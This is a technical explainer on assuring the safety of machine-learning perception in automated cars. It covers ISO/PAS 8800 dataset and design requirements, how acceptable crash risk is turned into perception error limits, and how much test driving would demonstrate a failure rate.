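Clause 11 treats the dataset as an engineering product with its own life cycle. Its subclauses cover requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, and a separate subclause covers dataset safety analysis. According to Hawkins, this analysis must identify insufficiencies in the data, their root causes and their potential to violate an AI safety requirement. Developers must then write dataset requirements that prevent or mitigate those insufficiencies, and keep each requirement traceable to the AI safety requirements.

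In the wheelchair example, the AI safety requirement might be to detect pedestrians, including wheelchair users, up to a stated distance. The matching dataset requirement would set minimum numbers of wheelchair users at different distances, angles and light levels. If it left them out, a reviewer who followed the link between the two requirements could notice before anyone trained the network. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025), which concerns an automotive perception component, counts writing requirements that can be traced this way among the most significant challenges in assuring machine learning.

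*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025), written by engineers at the chip maker Qualcomm, describes how to carry out these duties. It lists nine properties of a safe dataset, taken from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness means the data cover the input space, safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances. For example, a dataset without night images is incomplete if the car is meant to drive at night.

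Independence is the separation between a network's training data and its test data. Without it, a team can overestimate the network's performance even if every label is correct. This is an easy mistake to make with video, because neighbouring frames of one recording can end up in both sets, and the network is then tested on a pedestrian almost identical to one in its training data. Using the same streets for training and testing has a similar effect. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of two public datasets for online mapping, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, in which performance fell significantly on places absent from the training data.

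The Qualcomm engineers recommend four established methods for the safety analysis. SOTIF teams already use two of them, FMEA and STPA, to search for triggering conditions. The third is fault tree analysis, in which experts trace a hazard back to root causes, such as a lack of pedestrian examples. The fourth is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts use guidewords to look for gaps and errors in the data. For pedestrian data, "no" might lead them to check whether the dataset has no wheelchair users at night, "less" whether it has too few at long range, and "wrong" whether annotators marked some of them as cyclists. The guidewords make the search more orderly, but the experts still have to think of the specific gaps and errors themselves.

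Their sample requirements show how a dataset can pass verification and remain unsafe. One requires at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all fully annotated. This rule rightly rejects a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated, but it would accept 10,000 annotated images that include no wheelchair users. Another requires pedestrian samples in which other objects hide no more than 70% of the person. It accepts 70.0% and rejects 70.1%, but sets no minimum number of people who are 50% or 60% hidden. Both rules are easy to verify because software can count what they specify, but they would have to be far more specific to prevent the omission of wheelchair users.

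Maintenance is the last phase. Streets and road users change after the team has collected its images, so the dataset gradually stops resembling them. Cars on the road have no labels to compare with the detector's output. Abbaspour and colleagues therefore recommend watching for indirect signs, such as a change in the network's confidence or in the statistics of its internal features. These signs can reveal that something has changed, but the team needs new labelled data to tell whether the detector has become worse.

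### A stop-sign detector as a worked example

Hawkins applies these duties to a network that finds traffic signs in camera images, for a vehicle intended for UK roads. The available data are about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. Five data requirements cover the camera, the signs, the labels, the balance between classes, and the weather and lighting.

The team checked the German images against these requirements and made several changes. It removed signs that do not apply in the UK. It merged the rare classes of wildlife warning into one and used only some of the many speed-limit signs, so that the network would not learn mainly from the most common classes. It also found too few images with heavy rain, so it added synthetic ones, which it made with generative AI and checked by sampling.

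The rain gap shows the method at its best, because a written requirement made it possible to notice and count the missing data. But a network trained on artificial rain learns the generator's version of rain, which may differ from water on a real lens. Hawkins also allows altered images in the verification data. If the same generator supplied the rain for both training and verification, its flaws would appear in both, and the test could not reveal them.

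Completeness also requires more data than it seems to. The dataset must include samples of every viable combination of the listed features: four levels of rain, four of fog, four states of glare, three of ambient light, three of obscuration and three of damage to the sign. These make 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for each of the 43 classes would require more than 74,000 images, well above the number available. Some combinations cannot occur, but Hawkins notes that the list is also simplified. A real team has to decide which combinations it can leave out and justify that choice.

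To save time, the team built the detector from a network already trained to perceive roads for an automated truck, then trained it further on signs. The earlier images therefore also influence the detector, although the five requirements were written for the new sign images. A thorough dataset analysis would have to include the truck's data, but a company that buys a pre-trained network may not have access to the data used to train it.

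### Measures in the design

Better data cannot remove every insufficiency, so Clause 10 covers the choice of AI technology, architecture and development method. According to Hawkins, developers must justify that the technology can meet the safety requirements, define sufficient measures to ensure that it does, and argue that the combination is effective. Annex G gives examples of measures, but it is informative, so developers need not use any particular one. Its headings in ISO's August 2024 draft include redundancy, out-of-distribution data, uncertainty, saliency maps and monitoring.

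Redundancy lets a second channel compensate for an error in the first. For the missed wheelchair user, a lidar check could detect any large object in the car's path, whatever its class. The channels must fail for different reasons, though. A second camera network trained on the same labelled images would probably miss the wheelchair user too. A second channel can also be too crude, as in the road sweeper, where the pedestrian detected by the lidar counted only as a static obstacle.

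An out-of-distribution detector flags inputs that differ from the training data. It might flag a snowstorm if the training data contained no snow. A wheelchair user on a familiar crossing is harder to flag, because nearly everything else in the image is ordinary. A correct flag helps only if the car can respond safely, and the car cannot stop in the road every time it sees something unfamiliar.

Uncertainty estimation is supposed to indicate how far later software can rely on a symbol. Burton gives the usual condition for a well-calibrated network, which is that about 80% of the objects it reports with a confidence of 0.8 should be real detections. Because this condition is an average, a detector can satisfy it over all pedestrians and still be overconfident about wheelchair users, who are too rare to affect the figure. A more basic limit is that only reported objects have a score, so a person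 the detector misses has none.

Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. If the highlighted areas were mostly people's legs, engineers would have a clue to why the network misses seated people. The map helps engineers diagnose the failure but does not itself make the vehicle safer.

Hawkins also restates a duty to evaluate differences between the development environment and the car's hardware. Developers often train a network on large computers and then shrink it, for instance by rounding its weights, so it runs fast enough on the vehicle's chip. The smaller network is a different function from the one they first tested. Annex G of the draft covers this under the optimisation of parameters and an "analysis for differences".

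### Learning from test failures

Clause 13 covers safety analysis of the AI system and has a subclause on analysis "based on the results of testing". In conventional engineering, much of this analysis comes before the tests, because engineers can predict from a design how it will fail. They can predict much less from a network's design. A pedestrian detector's layers look the same whether or not it recognises wheelchair users, so its test failures become a main source of information about its weaknesses.

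Burton describes this as working back from specific failures found during validation to their causes and the improvements that would prevent them. For example, a team might collect every missed pedestrian and notice that many of them were seated. It would then form a hypothesis, add a dataset requirement, retrain and test again. Once the team has used test images to decide what the network should learn next, those images are no longer independent evidence, so the final test needs fresh ones. The analysis also can't explain failures that no test provoked.

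Developers can supplement it with the safety-related properties in Annex D. The annex is not public, but ISO describes these properties as a subset of the general AI properties in ISO/IEC 22989. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* lists lack of robustness, generalisation and explainability among the shortcomings that ISO/PAS 8800 addresses. A property such as robustness is too vague to test, but it becomes useful when a team asks what it would mean for a particular function, as a 2026 study did for hands-off driving.

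### The hands-off driving case

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026), also from Qualcomm, examines a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while they remain responsible for supervising it. A perception module decides whether the car is within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the function is designed to work. In the paper's scenario, the car is on a similar road near a motorway, but the module places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car may then compute a wrong path, leave its lane and hit something.

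Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to the situation, and how well they can control it. Together, the ratings give either a safety integrity level from A to D or "quality management" (QM), meaning ordinary quality processes are enough. The Qualcomm engineers rated the scenario S2 for severe injuries, E2 for low exposure and C2 for normally controllable. This gave QM, with a note that the driver is responsible for activating the function safely.

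The SOTIF assessment used the same severity and controllability ratings but reached a different result. Because both ratings were above zero, the engineers had to assess the remaining risk. The two results are compatible because this first SOTIF screening leaves out exposure. In the rating table the study reproduces, raising exposure from E2 to E3 would change QM to level A. It is a mistake to read QM as "harmless", though the study reports that people do.

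The engineers began with one SOTIF requirement for the module, which was to use diverse sensing to keep the function within its ODD. They then applied ISO/PAS 8800, considering three safety properties, a safety analysis, known insufficiencies, and measures inside and outside the car, and ended with nine requirements. The table lists the main ones.

| Starting point | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|
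| Robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1% with GPS errors of 5 m, moderate camera noise, and light to moderate bad weather |
| Reliability | At least 99% of classifications are correct, with at most one false classification in ten hours |
| Fairness | Accuracy differs by at most 2% between types of area and between dry and wet roads |
| Safety analysis | If confidence falls below 0.80, the system requests a driver alert and controlled slowing within 100 ms |
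| Known insufficiencies | If the estimated position drifts by more than 3 m in 30 seconds, the car alerts the driver and slows to 10 km/h or less |
| Measures outside the car | The map synchronises with a server at least every 24 hours |

A developer can test these statements, which was hardly possible with "diverse sensing". But the study presents the derivation as a proof of concept. The engineers assumed that the remaining risk was too high, chose illustrative thresholds and tested no module, so the study can't show that the nine requirements would make the car safer.

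Some of the numbers also conflict. If the module classifies the road as often as it must update its confidence score, at least five times a second, it makes at least 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors in 180,000 classifications, but the other half of the requirement allows one. The two halves are consistent only if "false classification" means a whole episode of wrong outputs. A module that is wrong with a confidence of 0.95 would also not trigger the confidence rule.

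Slowing to 10 km/h could itself be dangerous if the car really is on a motorway with fast traffic behind it. A measure that makes sense for the perception module can create a new hazard for the vehicle. Since ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards, the AI team would have to send this requirement back to the people who do that analysis.

### Principles in place of thresholds

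The stop-sign example supports ISO's view that AI has too many applications for a standard to set detailed requirements. Hawkins requires the network to detect a stop sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The distance depends on the car's speed and brakes, and the percentage depends on the camera's frame rate and how the decision software combines frames. A universal threshold would therefore be too strict for some cars and too lax for others, even if they all used the same network.

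ISO/PAS 8800 contains firm requirements, as Hawkins's lists show, but many of them require developers to justify a choice or to define "sufficient" measures. Two teams could follow them and produce detectors of very different quality, so much depends on the assurance argument and on whoever reviews it.

Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), who work for the consultancy Critical Systems Labs, call ISO/PAS 8800 "a significant step forward" and say it does more than patch AI onto a conventional approach. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, they recommend it as an interim solution for other industries because little of its content is specific to cars.

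Others object to what ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* considers it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but concludes that the limitations of neural networks are too varied for existing standards to cover fully. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises its treatment of systems that keep learning while they operate. The criticism would matter a great deal for a car that changed its own weights on the road, because the network in use would no longer be the one that was tested. It matters little for a detector whose weights stay fixed between updates, since Clause 14 has a subclause on retraining, revalidation and reapproval.

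The objection in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) is more serious for perception. A team using ISO/PAS 8800 needs to start with error rates or similar targets already derived from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle. The paper argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not supply this breakdown of risk for level 3 vehicles, which can hand control back to a person, and that ISO/PAS 8800 does not supply it either. The hands-off driving study has the same difficulty, though it concerns a level 2 car. Its engineers propose to tighten the thresholds if tests show too much risk, but this does not justify the initial figure of 99%.

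## How is an acceptable crash risk turned into a requirement on perception?

Engineers start from the rate of injury they accept for the whole vehicle. From this they calculate how often the vehicle can be allowed to behave hazardously, and then how often perception can be allowed to make the errors that cause this behaviour. ISO 21448 gives a formula for the first calculation. The second is harder because the effect of an error depends on how long it lasts and how the planner reacts to it.

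### Choosing an acceptance criterion

Engineers start from the acceptance criterion, which the 2021 draft of ISO 21448 defines as a criterion "representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk". It can be a number, such as one accident per so many kilometres, or a comparison. For example, if a lane-keeping function steers when it shouldn't, engineers may compare the disturbance with that from a gust of side wind.

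Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, list four rationales that the published standard gives for a numerical criterion. A system may have to be at least as safe overall as existing ones, reduce risk compared with human driving (a "positive risk balance"), keep risk as low as reasonably practicable, or add only a small fraction to the lowest natural death rate of any age group. They add that the standard promotes such numbers but doesn't require them, so developers may evaluate every risk qualitatively.

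BMW chose a positive risk balance for its first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. In the *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues illustrate the criterion with made-up statistics in which 140 people are severely injured and 10 die per billion hours of manual driving in such traffic. The human rate for severe injury or death is therefore 150 per billion hours, or 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The system has to stay below that rate by a chosen safety factor, and below the corresponding human rates for deaths and for injuries of any kind. Crashes that other road users cause and the system can't prevent do not count.

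Such a criterion is an average, so a car could meet it by protecting its occupants better while hitting more pedestrians. ISO 21448 partly guards against this because, according to Putze and colleagues, it also requires developers to show that no known scenario could lead to an unreasonable risk for specific road users.

### From injuries to false braking

Annex C.2 of ISO 21448 works through the next step for automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes hard for an object that isn't there may cause the car behind to run into it. As Putze and colleagues report, the annex writes the tolerable rate of harm as a product:

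*A* = *R* × *P*(exposure) × *P*(failed control) × *P*(severe outcome)

*A* is the tolerable rate of harm and *R* is the rate of the hazardous behaviour, here false braking. The three probabilities are that, once the behaviour occurs, someone is in a position to be harmed, nobody averts the collision, and the collision is severe enough to cause the harm. Dividing *A* by all three probabilities gives the highest tolerable *R*.

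The annex uses artificial values, and so does the following example.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Tolerable rate of severe injury from false braking | 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Chance that another car is following closely | 0.1 |
| Chance that its driver fails to avoid a collision | 0.1 |
| Chance that the collision causes a severe injury | 0.01 |
| Tolerable rate of false braking | 10⁻⁴ per hour |

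The car is allowed to brake falsely once in 10,000 hours of driving. Someone who drives 400 hours a year would experience this once in 25 years. A million cars driven that much would brake falsely 40,000 times a year, causing four severe injuries. ISO's annex then converts the tolerable rate of false braking into a validation target, which is an amount of test driving.

The annex's formula gives a limit for the vehicle's behaviour but not for perception, so engineers have to divide the 10⁻⁴ among the possible causes of that behaviour. Suppose they give half of it to "ghosts", objects that perception reports although nothing is there, and leave the rest for other causes, such as a planner that misjudges where a real pedestrian is going. If one in ten lasting ghosts appears where the planner would brake for it, perception may produce at most one lasting ghost every 2,000 hours, or one every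 216 million frames at 30 frames per second. Ghosts that vanish after a single frame can be far more common, provided that the tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, discards them.

This limit covers only false detections. Engineers could easily meet it by raising the detector's confidence threshold, but the detector would then miss more pedestrians. They therefore also need a limit on misses, and a detector that meets both limits at the same threshold.

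They also have to decide what counts as false braking, since a full stop on a motorway endangers far more people than a brief touch of the brakes. Putze and colleagues found that ISO 21448 uses the term "hazardous behaviour" throughout but never defines it. The 2021 draft does allow an acceptance criterion to set the boundary with physical parameters, such as how hard and how long a car brakes. If a team includes gentler braking, it will count more events, but the average event will be less likely to injure someone, so the rate and the probabilities must use the same boundary.

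### Objections to the formula

Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center accept breaking down the risk but find three faults in the annex's version. One is that the formula uses the probability that a collision is severe, when it should use the probability that a collision following false braking is severe. These probabilities can differ greatly. If most rear-end collisions in the accident statistics happened in slow traffic, those statistics would understate the danger of an emergency stop at 130 km/h.

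The formula also treats one hazardous behaviour at a time, though several can lead to the same injury. In one example, plates of ice slide off the roof of a lorry and hit the automated car behind. This can happen because the perception system could barely detect the ice, so the car did not keep a larger distance, or because the car swerved in a badly specified way when the ice fell. Injuries from both causes count towards the same tolerable rate, so engineers have to add the two injury rates together.

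Finally, the three probabilities depend on the system as well as on traffic, although the annex assumes that they are "known from field data". A car that drives itself only in traffic jams nearly always has another car close behind it. Raising the chance of exposure in the braking example from 0.1 to 0.9 would reduce the tolerable rate to one false braking in 90,000 hours. But severe injuries are less likely at jam speeds, so the probability of severe injury would have to be lowered.

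Putze and colleagues propose a sum in place of the single product. For each combination of triggering condition *T*, hazardous behaviour *B* and hazardous event *E*, engineers multiply four probabilities:

*P*(harm) ≤ Σ *P*(*T*) × *P*(*B* | *T*) × *P*(*E* | *B*, *T*) × *P*(harm | *E*, *B*, *T*)

The vertical bar means "given". The sum corrects all three faults in principle, but every term now needs its own evidence, and Putze and colleagues leave how to obtain it to future research. The inequality also assumes that harm arises only from combinations that somebody has identified, so it does not cover unknown hazardous scenarios.

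### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of the AI team

Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to derive requirements for the AI system. ISO's public preview shows only the clause's headings, which include refining the input space, restricting output insufficiencies, and designing metrics, measurements and thresholds. Abbaspour and colleagues list the recommended starting material, which includes the allocated safety requirements, the safety analyses and insufficiencies found during operation.

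For a pedestrian detector, refining the input space means replacing "pedestrians on roads" with a list of the people, places and conditions that matter. Such a list can leave out pedestrians on motorways. In UL Solutions' *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*, the safety engineer Kaushik Madala says engineers tend to assume that pedestrians never cross motorways, yet about 18% of US pedestrian deaths happen on freeways and highways. Madala adds that if camera images blur slightly at 60 mph, the team has to find out whether the detector still works as well as it does at lower speeds.

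To restrict output insufficiencies, the team chooses a metric, which defines the errors it counts, and a threshold, which limits how often the detector may make them. An overall figure is a poor choice of metric because, as Madala explains, an accuracy of 95% need not hold for every group of pedestrians. For example, if 95% of the people in the test set wear common clothing, a detector that finds 97% of them and only 57% of the rest still scores 95%.

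These steps help a team that already knows roughly how good its detector has to be. Werling and colleagues find that the standards lack this figure for level 3 cars. They write that ISO 21448 suggests deriving it from the vehicle's acceptance criterion but "stays vague on how to accomplish that".

They single out level 3 because at lower levels a driver supervises the car. Engineers can make a lane-keeping system safe by limiting its steering force with a simple mechanism, so that the driver can always overrule it. The remaining failures are mild, so one in every 1,000 hours may be acceptable, and a road test of the whole car can demonstrate that rate. At level 3 the driver is not watching the road, so the tolerable failure rate is far too low to demonstrate by test drives alone. Engineers therefore need targets for the components.

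The objection is fair on the public evidence. The example in Annex C.2 goes no further than the vehicle's behaviour, and Madala says that how well a model must perform, given the vehicle's acceptance criteria, is "still an open question". The objection applies mainly to ISO 21448, because ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards.

### BMW's method for a level 3 car

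Werling and colleagues explain their solution with a hypothetical example. A car in a traffic jam has stopped halfway between two lanes. The vehicle ahead of the automated car steers around it, and the automated car suddenly has to deal with an obstacle that partly blocks its lane.

The engineers begin by pairing each such scenario with a hazardous behaviour, here a failure to react. They ignore the cause at this stage, which keeps the number of cases manageable. Since a missed obstacle matters only when there is an obstacle, they count failures per encounter, not per hour as with false braking:

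rate of injury = rate of the scenario × *P*(no reaction) × *P*(collision) × *P*(injury)

The engineers assume that the scenario occurs once in 50 hours, that a car that doesn't react always crashes, and that one crash in ten is fatal. A car that never reacted would therefore cause a death every 500 hours. If the engineers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the car may fail to react in at most one in two million encounters (5 × 10⁻⁷).

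Some scenarios need no such limit. In another example, a tree falls between the automated car and the vehicle ahead so rarely that the engineers accept the risk without any countermeasure. If a limit looks unattainable, the engineers can remove the function, such as automatic lane changes.

For the blocked lane, the engineers design the car so that no single sensor has to meet the limit. The camera, radar and lidar channels each have their own detection software, and the car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three request it. If each channel misses the obstacle with probability *p*, independently of the others, two or more miss it with a probability of about 3*p*². The whole car may miss only one obstacle in two million, so each channel may miss roughly one in 2,450 (*p* ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴).

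The gain depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues warn that radar and lidar can both struggle to tell stationary objects from the background, and the obstacle in this scenario is stationary. If both sensors fail together in one encounter in 100,000, the car fails 20 times as often as the limit allows, even with a perfect camera.

The engineers measure each channel by the distance at which it locates the obstacle accurately enough, then look for conditions that shorten this distance. In a demonstration with simulated data, 100 trials that changed one condition at a time did not show that the angle of the stopped car mattered. The angle had an effect only at higher speed, and these trials had varied it only at low speed. A set of 96 trials that covered every combination of conditions showed the effect.

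The engineers next combine the measurements with fleet data on how often each speed, angle and position occurs. They include dependencies, such as rain that both shortens detection distance and lengthens braking distance. They then simulate random encounters from this model and calculate the impact speed and chance of injury in each. In the worked example, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a rate of severe injury or worse of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The rate for this single scenario was more than seven times the human rate for all driving in traffic jams.

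The team then examines which inputs contribute most to the risk. In this example it was the automated car's own speed, so the team added a rule that limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. The team repeats the simulation after each change until the total risk over all scenarios meets the acceptance criterion. After release, it monitors the fleet for signs that the model was wrong.

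Werling and colleagues found this breakdown missing from the standards, and BMW used the method to develop a production car and get it approved. The published numbers are illustrative, so outsiders can't check whether the real car met its targets. Werling and colleagues report that the fleet is performing as expected but give no data. They also concede that they know of no method that guarantees a complete list of scenarios. This problem would be worse in a city, which has many more kinds of road user than a motorway jam.

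### Why per-frame accuracy is the wrong unit

BMW's detection distance describes a whole encounter with an obstacle. Detector developers often measure per-frame accuracy instead, which is the share of images in which the detector finds what it should. This figure doesn't include the order of the errors, so it doesn't show how many misses occur in a row, which Burton proposes to limit.

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and ten misses in a row are dangerous. If misses are independent from frame to frame, the chance that ten given consecutive frames are all misses is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If a miss in the first frame always continues through the other nine, the chance is 10⁻². Between these extremes, the chance depends on how likely one miss is to follow another.

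| Chance that the next frame is also a miss | Chance that a given run of ten is all misses |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent frames) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.9 | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 (misses persist) | 10⁻² |

The per-frame accuracy is 99% in every row. Real misses tend to persist across frames because the pedestrian's clothes and lighting stay the same. This may explain why two of the cars Kidd and Spivey tested never slowed for the reflective strips.

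Hawkins's 95% requirement for the stop-sign detector has the same weakness if the team averages the detection rate over all signs. A detector that found 19 of 20 signs in every frame and never found the other one would pass.

### Working out which sequences are dangerous

Czarnecki and Kuwajima's *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) replaces the single error with the hazardous error pattern, which describes how large errors must be and how long they must last to cause hazardous behaviour. In their method, engineers work backwards to determine which lapses in braking would cause a crash, then which planner inputs would produce those lapses, and then which detector errors would produce those inputs.

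In their main example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The planner brakes gently, at 1 m/s², to stop 5 metres short. The approach takes 15 seconds, divided into 150 steps of 0.1 seconds, with one frame per step. Whenever the stationary vehicle is missing from the object list, the planner treats the road as clear, so it stops braking and may speed up. When the vehicle reappears, the planner brakes harder, at up to 8 m/s², to make up for the lost distance.

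A crash becomes possible once the lapses add up to 1.97 seconds, so fewer than 19 misses in the 150 frames can't cause a collision, wherever they fall. The worst class of injury requires lapses totalling at least 3.57 seconds. Timing also matters. A single lapse of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment led to an impact at 6 m/s, the same speed as two lapses that together lasted 4 seconds.

The limit of 19 is conservative in one respect, because a tracker can bridge short gaps in detection. Czarnecki and Kuwajima found the exact effect of their tracker hard to express, so they relied on the fact that it can remove misses but never add any.

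Given this result, the perception team should measure the share of approaches with at least 19 misses. A test of 100 such approaches, with 15,000 frames and 150 misses, has a per-frame accuracy of 99% however the misses are distributed. If they are spread evenly, each approach has one or two and no collision is possible. But if they come in clusters of 19 or more, as many as seven approaches could end in a crash.

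To connect this share to the acceptance criterion, engineers group driving situations by conditions such as the type of vehicle ahead, road layout and weather. They estimate the probability of the dangerous pattern in each group, multiply it by how often the group occurs, and add the results. If the total is too high, they can improve the detector, give the planner larger safety margins or exclude the worst conditions from the ODD.

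Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that engineers who do this need not identify triggering conditions, although ISO 21448 calls for them. A particular miss may come from an unusual background or a pattern of noise that nobody can describe. Engineers can estimate the miss rate without knowing the causes, as long as the test data resemble future driving, but they still need to know the causes to repair the detector.

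Their simplified example ignores reaction time and assumes accurate distance measurements. They also modelled other situations, including a vehicle merging ahead and a failure to give way at a junction, but left steering errors to future work.

### Errors that matter to the planner

The braking example also shows that a large error can be harmless. Czarnecki and Kuwajima made the car brake at 86% of the level it needed throughout the approach. It overshot its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because the planner continually recalculates the braking and corrects for the earlier shortfall. Even at half the necessary level, the car would use up less than 2 of the 5 metres in front of it. In their equations, the car would brake at half the necessary level if it underestimated its own speed by 29%. The planner can't correct in this way for a vehicle missing from the object list.

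A metric that suits the planner therefore weights an error by how much it changes the car's behaviour. BMW's simulation includes a simple version of this. Each channel requests braking either at the distance the car needs to stop safely or at the distance where it detects the obstacle, whichever is shorter. At 60 km/h, with braking at 7 m/s², the car needs about 20 metres to stop, plus the distance it covers while reacting and a margin for error. Detecting an obstacle at 80 metres instead of 60 therefore doesn't change when the car brakes, while detecting it at 15 metres instead of 25 makes a collision likely.

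Madala similarly says in the interview with UL Solutions that the first thing to check about any metric is whether it helps show that the vehicle will meet its acceptance criteria. Most common metrics do not, because their designers built them to compare detectors, without any particular vehicle in mind.

### What happens when the planner changes

A requirement that fits one planner may not fit another. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's limit of 19 misses holds for a planner that starts braking early and gently. If the manufacturer replaces it with one that waits longer and brakes at 3 m/s², the same equations give a limit of about 1.2 seconds, so 11 misses could be enough for a crash. Keeping the gentle planner but letting it stop 2 metres behind the other vehicle, instead of 5, would reduce the limit to 12.

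A detector that often loses a vehicle for 15 frames would have met the old requirement, but the same detector would be dangerous with either new planner. In BMW's example, by contrast, the engineers reduced the risk without improving any sensor, by making the car drive more slowly past queuing traffic.

This makes the derivation circular. The perception team needs to know how the planner behaves before it can set limits on perception errors, while the planner's designers need to know what errors to expect before they can choose safety margins. The planner also affects what the sensors record. A car that follows more closely has a narrower view past the vehicle in front, and a faster car may record blurrier images. Error rates measured with one planner may therefore not apply after the planner changes.

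Teams can handle the circularity by repeating the derivation whenever either side changes, as BMW does during development. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes similar feedback under ISO/PAS 8800 between an AI system and the safety concept of the surrounding system. Alternatively, the teams can agree on a contract with a fixed limit, such as at most ten misses per approach, and require every later planner to tolerate that many. This lets them work separately, but the limit has to suit the most demanding planner they expect to use, so the detector may have to be better than the current car needs.

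Both solutions require engineers to work out how the planner responds to errors. Czarnecki and Kuwajima could do so because their planner and tracker follow rules that fit into a few equations. They consider the same analysis typically infeasible for components that rely on deep neural networks, so they measure the detector statistically. If a neural network also did the planning, engineers would have to estimate the limit of 19 misses instead of deriving it from the planner's rules. They could do this by feeding the planner faulty object lists in simulation and observing which ones lead to a crash.

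## How much testing would show that the requirement is met?

To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once in 10 million hours, a developer would have to drive it for about 30 million hours without a failure and without changing its software. A thousand cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years. Every method of reducing this testing adds an assumption, and several of these assumptions are hard to check for perception.

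### The zero-failure bound

Suppose failures occur randomly and independently, at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of driving *T* hours without a failure is then e^(−λ*T*), which is e⁻³, or about 5%, when λ equals 3/*T*. A developer who sees no failure in *T* hours can therefore rule out rates above 3/*T* with 95% confidence, because a car with a higher rate would fail in more than 95% of such tests.

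The rule also applies to failures per encounter. In BMW's illustrative example, the car may fail to react to a partly blocked lane at most once in two million encounters. Showing this takes six million encounters without a failure. If a car meets such an obstacle once every 50 hours, collecting these encounters would take 300 million hours of ordinary driving. By contrast, showing that the car brakes falsely at most once in 10,000 hours takes only 30,000 hours, which a test fleet can drive.

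Any failure during the test makes it longer. For a limit of one failure in 10 million hours, the test lengths are:

| Failures during the test | Hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million |
| 1 | 47 million |
| 3 | 78 million |
| 10 | 170 million |

A car that meets the requirement can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a failure. Even at a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%. Developers therefore need a car whose failure rate is far below the limit, or a longer test that allows some failures.

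The software has to stay the same during the test because hours driven by an older version are evidence about that version. A team that corrects each failure and restarts the test also gets more chances to pass by luck. A car exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, so if a team tests 14 such versions, there is about a one-half chance that at least one passes.

### Kalra and Paddock, and the fleets of 2026

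In 2016, Kalra and Paddock argued in *Driving to Safety* that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone. If a car drives *n* miles without a failure, the confidence that its chance of completing a mile without failure is at least *R* is *C* = 1 − *Rⁿ*. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that an automated car does no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously at the time. A fleet of 100 cars, driving around the clock at 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles.

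These 275 million miles are a minimum, because the calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. To estimate the same death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles. To show that its cars are 20% better than human drivers, the fleet would need about 11 billion. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

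Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo's *Safety Impact* reports that the company's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the total six months earlier at 170.7 million. Waymo reports that its fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, it covers in under six weeks the distance Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would cover in a year.

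This mileage is enough to answer some of the questions they raised. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with serious or fatal injuries, compared with an expected 58 for average human drivers in the same areas. Three events in 271.3 million miles give an upper bound of about 0.03 per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.21. For less severe crashes, IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* provides an independent count of 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

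Fatal crashes are so rare that Waymo states it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of them, and it publishes no separate figure for them. At 4 million miles a week, 8.8 billion miles would take 42 years. Even a requirement of one failure in 10 million hours can't yet be shown to be met, because 271.3 million miles at 25 mph is about 11 million hours, roughly a third of what the zero-failure test needs.

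Waymo also pools the miles of many software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each. A single unchanged release would need 69 weeks to cover 275 million miles at the current pace. The pooled record is good evidence that the company's way of developing and releasing software has worked so far, but weaker evidence about the next release. Waymo decides on each release by other methods and uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

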